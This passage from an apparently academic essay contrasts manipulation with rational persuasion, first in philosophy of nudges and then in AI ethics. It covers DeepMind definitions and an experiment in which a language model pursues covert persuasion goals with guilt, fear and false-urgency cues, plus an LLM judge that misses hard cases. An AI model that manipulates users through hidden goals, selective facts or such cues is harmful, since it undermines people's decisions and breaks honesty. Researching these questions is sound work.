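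On this view, the airline is at fault mainly for the quality of the reasons it supplies, and much less for how they reach the customer. A defender of the bypass account therefore does not have to condemn pension defaults, but she also cannot explain what is wrong with the insurance box by saying that it bypasses reason. She could say that the box subverts the customer's reasoning, but that would bring her close to Mills's view and leave her with the problem of Gorin's Trust Me case, where the reasons were good.

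Levy's comparison also covers more than manipulation. An employer who has never thought about its pension form may leave in place a default that serves its staff badly. Levy counts this as undermining the staff's autonomy and suggests that there may even be an obligation to nudge in such cases. But few people would accuse the employer of manipulating anyone, so supplying bad reasons cannot be all there is to manipulation.

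### Nudges to reason

Levy's earlier paper defends a narrower class of nudges, which he calls "nudges to reason" because they make people more responsive to genuine evidence. He begins with the difficulty of correcting political myths. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave people news articles suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. Conservatives who also read an authoritative correction agreed with the claim more strongly than those who did not.

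How well a correction works depends partly on who delivers it. Adam Berinsky found that when Republicans corrected myths about President Obama's health care law, they persuaded both liberals and conservatives. A critic might say that choosing the messenger plays on something non-rational, because evidence is equally good whoever delivers it. Levy answers that the source is part of the evidence, since people have good reason to trust someone who admits what she would rather deny. He argues that the mental filters that check a speaker's track record and goodwill are part of reasoning because they reliably support better deliberation.

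By that standard, some nudges do bypass reasoning. If missing a threat was once far more harmful than a false alarm, people may have evolved mechanisms that raise many false alarms. Such mechanisms do not reliably track the truth, and Levy does not defend nudges that work through them, even when they happen to lead people to the right answer. He does not apply this exception to cigarette packets, but fear may well be such a mechanism, in which case his defense would not cover the picture of diseased lungs.

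Keeling (2017), in *Autonomy, Nudging and Post-Truth Politics*, objects that an influence can fail to respect autonomy without bypassing deliberation. Suppose you must choose between A and B, and only two pieces of evidence are relevant. Either one alone would give you overriding reason to choose A, but both together favor B. Someone who tells you about only one of them uses your reasoning to get you to choose A. Keeling calls this deception, and it resembles the way Breakey's Anna argues with Bob. His second example is a law requiring a newspaper to print some arguments against its political standpoint, to make its readers receptive to other sources. He thinks the law fails to treat readers as people who have already weighed up which newspaper to trust, and that they deserve to be treated that way whether or not they have.

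In *Nudges to reason*, Levy (2017) agrees that nudges can threaten autonomy without bypassing reasoning. But he replies that arguments can too, and critics of nudging set out to show that nudges are more suspect than arguments. He adds that if the newspaper law is public, it deceives nobody, and readers are free to skip the articles.

Levy seems right about the newspaper. Keeling's first example is more troubling when applied to the choice of messenger. Suppose officials ask fifty Republican politicians to correct a myth, only one agrees, and they broadcast his statement without mentioning the other forty-nine. The audience has good reason to be impressed by a reluctant witness, but less reason than it thinks, because it doesn't know about the refusals. Levy could fairly call this deception and point out that a debater can quote just as selectively. Still, anyone looking for the most persuasive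 messenger will be tempted to do this. Keeling and Levy at least agree that engaging someone's reason is not enough to respect her autonomy.

### A drug in the cafeteria

Thomas Douglas, in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, argues that Levy's defense of nudges may also apply to some nonconsensual neurointerventions. He describes a prison cafeteria where the staff put the healthiest food at eye level. He then imagines that the staff also spray a thirst-inducing hormone into the air, because the prisoners drink too little in the cool room. In both cases the staff explain what they are doing and why, and the prisoners have nowhere else to eat. Douglas expects most people to think that the spray fails to treat the prisoners as rational agents.

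Levy could say that placing the food at eye level is a way of recommending it and using the spray is not. Douglas replies that people are responding to a recommendation only if they are somewhat sensitive to whether anyone is making one. He imagines someone who takes every receipt she finds on the ground as advice to visit the shop that issued it. Even if somebody had once left a receipt there as advice, she would not be recognizing a recommendation. In a study of food placement by Floor Kroese and colleagues, only 3 of 91 participants correctly identified the nudge afterwards, and it worked equally well whether or not the researchers disclosed their purpose. The participants seem to have responded to how prominent the food was, regardless of why it was prominent. Levy's reading therefore fits defaults better than it fits food placement.

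Levy might adopt a looser standard, on which a nudge gives someone a reason if it expresses the thought that she has one and her response is sensitive to whether she does. But suppose the staff spray the hormone because they think the prisoners have reason to drink, and it works more strongly on those who are more dehydrated and so have more reason to drink. By the looser standard, the hormone gives them reasons. Douglas concludes that defenders of nudging must either find a relevant difference between nudges and the hormone or accept that some brain interventions without consent treat people as rational agents.

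One possible difference is that thirst normally indicates that the body needs water, but the spray causes thirst by other means. Even if the prisoner needs water, his thirst is in a sense forged evidence of that need. Placing food at eye level does not forge evidence if the cook really does recommend that food. This answer is a problem for Levy because it again requires diners to be responding to the cook's recommendation.

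The alternative is to accept Douglas's conclusion and explain the objection to the spray differently. Douglas mentions that the spray may violate the prisoners' right to bodily integrity, which would wrong them even if it did not affect their reasoning. If that is why people object to the spray, it is a weaker counterexample to Levy than it first appears.

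## How AI ethics separates persuasion from manipulation

The bypass account remains common in AI research despite philosophers' objections. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for language models, defines manipulation as strategic, covert influence that "interferes with, overrides, or bypasses" people's rational deliberation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gives a similar description but says manipulation is often, but not always, covert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead describes manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, and notes that researchers disagree about how to tell it from legitimate influence. Google DeepMind's researchers have developed working definitions of the distinction and used them in a large experiment, which gives some idea of how well the distinction works in practice.

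### DeepMind's definitions

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) includes a chapter on influence that Klenk co-wrote. According to the chapter, manipulation bypasses a person's rational capabilities "at least in paradigmatic cases". Gorin's counterexamples are compatible with this claim because they show only that some manipulation does not bypass those capabilities. The chapter also treats covertness as common in manipulation but neither necessary nor sufficient for it. In one of its examples, developers train a fitness assistant to maximize engagement. The assistant might keep quiet about the risks of excessive exercise, or exploit users' worries about their bodies by telling them to keep working out so that they are "date ready". A badly specified training objective could produce this behavior even if nobody at the company planned it.

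El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" for both rational persuasion and manipulation. They define an AI system's output as rationally persuasive if

- the system generates and communicates it in a manner likely to convince users to shape, reinforce or change their behaviors, beliefs or preferences;
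- it does this by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

An output is manipulative if

- it is likely to convince users in the same way;
- it does this by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or by misrepresenting information;
- it is likely to undermine users' decision-making, whether by reducing their cognitive autonomy or by harming the quality or integrity of the process.

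Neither definition mentions intention or concealment, although Susser, a co-author, had earlier defined manipulation as hidden influence. Because the definitions describe outputs, a developer can apply them to a piece of text without first attributing an intention to the system. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite proven health benefits and shame a client about their body in the same conversation.

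They also separate process harm, which lies in how a system influences someone, from outcome harm, which results from the influence. For them, manipulation always involves process harm and rational persuasion never does, but either can lead to outcome harm. For example, an assistant might give someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and the new diet might turn into an eating disorder. El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harm, partly because they think there is wide agreement that it is bad. But there is much less agreement about which influences are manipulative.

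Two years later, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) changed the wording, defining manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". This is close to Gorin's "bypass or subvert". The new definition adds "deliberately", and the new account of rational persuasion requires the persuader's goals to be transparent. In support, the paper cites Klenk, Noggle and Susser, who hold three different views of what manipulation is.

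### Where the definitions strain

"Exploiting heuristics" covers a lot of harmless influence. El-Sayed and colleagues list defaults among the mechanisms of AI persuasion, but Levy would regard a sensible default as advice. Whether an assistant manipulates a user by preselecting a good pension contribution therefore depends on the clause about degraded decision-making. That clause contains several standards that can conflict. The default might improve the quality of the user's decision while leaving her less in control of it. If the loss of control is enough, many ordinary nudges are manipulative, but if the standard is quality, nobody can classify the default without knowing what the user should contribute.

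The 2024 definition also counts some factual errors as manipulation. Suppose a chatbot makes a mistake and confidently tells someone the wrong dose of a medicine. The answer is likely to convince her, misrepresents information and degrades her decision, so it meets all three conditions, yet most people would call it an error rather than manipulation. The word "deliberately" in the 2026 definition excludes this case, but then someone has to explain what it means for a chatbot to act deliberately.

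To measure manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues count eight manipulative cues, which are tactics that they treat as signs of it:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, which means attributing bad qualities to an out-group or unfairly blaming someone
- making users doubt their environment
- making users doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

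They define an appeal to fear as one that exaggerates or invents a danger, so an accurate warning should not count. But applying this definition requires knowing how great the danger is. For example, one topic in their experiment was police use of live facial recognition, which has led to the jailing of innocent people. Whether a reply that dwells on those cases exaggerates the danger depends on how often they happen.

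The definition of an appeal to guilt has no exception for guilt that someone ought to feel, so Irving's remarks to Tonya would count even if her plan were seriously immoral. The definition of doubt about one's environment is also broad. It includes raising questions about information from other people, institutions or the news, so it could cover a chatbot that correctly tells a user that a news story is false.

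### The experiment

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Each study covered public policy, finance or health. Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on whether the government should invest in high-speed rail, how to divide money between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two supplements they preferred. They then learned more about the subject in one of three ways:

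- Some read static cards that favored one side, without using AI.
- Some chatted with a model that had a covert goal of winning them over to one side. The researchers had told this model not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
- Some chatted with a model that had a covert goal and instructions to pursue it with manipulative cues.

The chats lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had two chances to act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus. In the other studies, they could ask to see an adviser. They could also stake their bonus on their investment strategy in the investment studies, or give up part of it for a trial of the supplement in the supplement studies. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

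A second language model checked the policy conversations and found at least one cue in 30.3 percent of replies from the model instructed to use cues, and in 8.8 percent of replies from the model given only a covert goal. These figures are rough because the judging model, though about 95 percent accurate on clear, expert-labeled examples, was only 57 percent accurate on harder replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. In a small sample of these hard cases, agreement between experts and the judge was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The gap between the two conditions is wide enough that it is probably real.

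The table shows how often people's views moved toward the side the cards or the model favored. The percentages are calculated from the counts in Akbulut and colleagues. "Strengthened" means a person started neutral or on that side and moved at least halfway toward the end of the scale. "Reversed" means a person started on the other side and crossed the midpoint.

| Outcome | Static cards | Covert goal only | Covert goal and cues |
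|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: reversed | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: reversed | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: reversed | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy, both models changed more minds than the cards did and got more people to sign the petition, but neither had a significant effect on donations. The two models did not differ significantly on any of these measures. In finance, both models also made people more willing to stake their bonus, but not more willing to see an adviser. The instructions to use cues significantly affected only how many people strengthened their view.

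In the health studies, by contrast, the model with only a covert goal strengthened fewer views than the cards did, and the model instructed to use cues reversed significantly more views than either. Neither model significantly changed what people did. The reversals may not show that manipulation works better than argument, because participants also rated the health model without those instructions as less knowledgeable, less helpful and more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety guardrails on health topics made conversations less engaging. They did not count cues in the health studies, so it is hard to tell whether the cues or a livelier conversation caused the additional reversals.

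Results also varied by country, and India differed most from the other two. Indian participants were more likely to act on their views about policy and health, but fewer of them had strengthened those views.

El-Sayed and colleagues had expected process harms to make harmful outcomes more likely. Akbulut and colleagues found no simple relationship between cues and changes of mind that would let a developer estimate a model's influence before release by counting its cues. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief and behavior, while maligning others and casting doubt on the user's environment were correlated with more change in belief. These correlations were not corrected for the number of comparisons. The model may also have appealed to guilt in response to a participant's resistance instead of causing it.

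Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of success "persuasive efficacy" because it counts all persuasion, whether someone changed her mind because of an excellent argument or gave in to a guilt trip. They use it as a proxy for outcome harm, but by their own definition a change of mind is harmful only if it goes against the person's interests, and coming to support high-speed rail doesn't obviously make anyone worse off. They could not ethically have caused serious harm in an experiment, so the results show how persuasive the model was but give little evidence of how much harm it would do.

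### What a count of cues misses

The covert-goal condition looks a lot like Gorin's cases, although Akbulut and colleagues do not make the comparison. The man in Trust Me gave good arguments to serve a hidden purpose. The model also had a hidden purpose, along with instructions not to deceive. On policy, it changed minds about as often as the model instructed to manipulate, even though more than 90 percent of its replies contained no cue. Participants rated it 3.7 out of 5 on average for offering "a balanced and objective perspective", so they do not seem to have found it one-sided. If Gorin is right that sound arguments can be manipulative, a count of cues could miss most of the manipulation in this condition.

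The 8.8 percent figure should be interpreted cautiously. It is a share of replies, and each conversation contained several. If cues occurred at random, about 37 percent of five-reply conversations would contain at least one. The researchers also did not report whether the arguments in the other replies were sound. However, Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in which the amount of factual information in a model's replies was among the main sources of its persuasiveness, so facts plausibly accounted for much of the persuasion here too.

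The model probably chose its facts selectively, since it had to argue for one side, and in that respect it resembles Breakey's Anna. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking and lack of transparency as persuasive mechanisms, but neither is among the eight cues. The definitions do not settle the case either. The model's replies were rational persuasion by the 2024 definition if its facts were relevant and its reasons sound. They were not rational persuasion by the 2026 definition, because the goal was hidden, but they were manipulation only if hiding a goal circumvents or depreciates someone's capacity to reason.

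A defender of the bypass account could argue that it does, because people who know they are talking to an advocate can discount what they hear and look for opposing arguments. Telling half of the participants about the model's goal would test this. The static cards can't serve as the comparison, because they were also one-sided, and in the policy studies they were presented as summaries of top search results.

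### Klenk's objection to bypassing as a design standard

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that the choice of definition affects what designers look for and what they build. If manipulation is hidden influence, for instance, a disclaimer may be enough to prevent it, but a disclaimer does nothing about open pressure. He thinks bypassing rationality is a poor standard for design for three reasons:

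- It misses peer pressure and charm.
- It wrongly includes testimony, because people often accept what a credible source tells them without consciously reasoning about it, as well as useful mental shortcuts.
- It is harder to apply than the hidden-influence standard.

Klenk equates bypassing rationality with bypassing conscious deliberation. Levy would reject that reading, and with it the complaint about testimony. But Levy's own test, whether a mechanism has the function of responding to reasons, would be even harder for a product team to apply.

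DeepMind's approach avoids part of the objection. Its list of cues includes pressure to conform, which covers the peer pressure that Klenk thinks a bypassing standard misses. A developer can also treat a cue as a reason to look more closely at a conversation, without claiming that every cue is manipulative. But Klenk doubts that the words of a text can show whether it is manipulative. For example, "You promised to give it to me!" might be a guilt trip or a fair reminder. The judging model's poor results on hard cases suggest that he is at least partly right.

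He proposes asking instead whether a system chose its means of influence in order to reveal reasons to the user. He suggests comparing what the system said with what it would have said if that had been its aim. DeepMind has already run a similar comparison in simulated conversations. Cues appeared in 64.5 percent of replies from a model told to use them, 22.3 percent from a version given only a covert goal, and 1.9 percent from a version asked simply to help the user decide. Also checking which facts each version mentioned or left out might reveal selective argument that counting cues misses.

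Klenk acknowledges that his account might imply that all generative AI is manipulative, which would make the account useless to designers. He also writes in *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) that influence with a good purpose is still ethically problematic if it bypasses a person's reasoning or consent.

### Systems that may lack intentions

Many accounts of manipulation require an intention, and it is unclear whether AI systems have any. One response is to drop the requirement, as the 2024 definition does. Klenk drops it by looking at a feature's function instead. If a "watch next video" button functions to keep people watching rather than to reveal reasons to watch, it can be manipulative whatever its designer intended. But looking only at outputs may not distinguish a model that doesn't know a fact from one instructed to hide it, since both may produce exactly the same text.

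Another response is that only people manipulate and that AI is one of their tools. This fits a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write messages, but it fits less well when a system optimizing for engagement comes to use guilt trips that nobody asked for. In the DeepMind experiment, the researchers gave one model a goal and told it not to deceive, but some of its replies still contained manipulative cues.

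A more cautious option is to speak of manipulation-like influence, which leaves open whether the system really manipulates. Gabriel and colleagues, similarly careful about deception, doubt that assistants can literally intend to cause false beliefs but warn that they may cause them anyway. They note that researchers can define intention in a way that applies to AI systems. Talk of manipulation-like influence avoids a difficult argument about machine minds, but developers would still have to decide whether to prevent such influence as they would manipulation.

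Another approach considers how much care the designer took. Klenk describes a website owner who lets software test several versions of the site and automatically adopt the most effective one. The winning design may trick or trap customers, which the owner did not intend, but the owner was indifferent to how the design got its results. This approach explains whom to blame, but it doesn't identify which outputs are manipulative, since even a careful developer's chatbot may produce a guilt trip. It is probably most workable to judge outputs without reference to intention and developers by the care they took.

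European law puts more weight on harm. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Besides significant harm, the European Parliament's 2023 draft, which Gabriel and colleagues quote, required a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique that appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. Distorting the person's behavior could be the technique's objective or only its effect, so the developer did not always have to intend it. A chatbot's guilt trip that did no significant harm would have fallen outside the ban, although DeepMind's researchers would still count it as a process harm.
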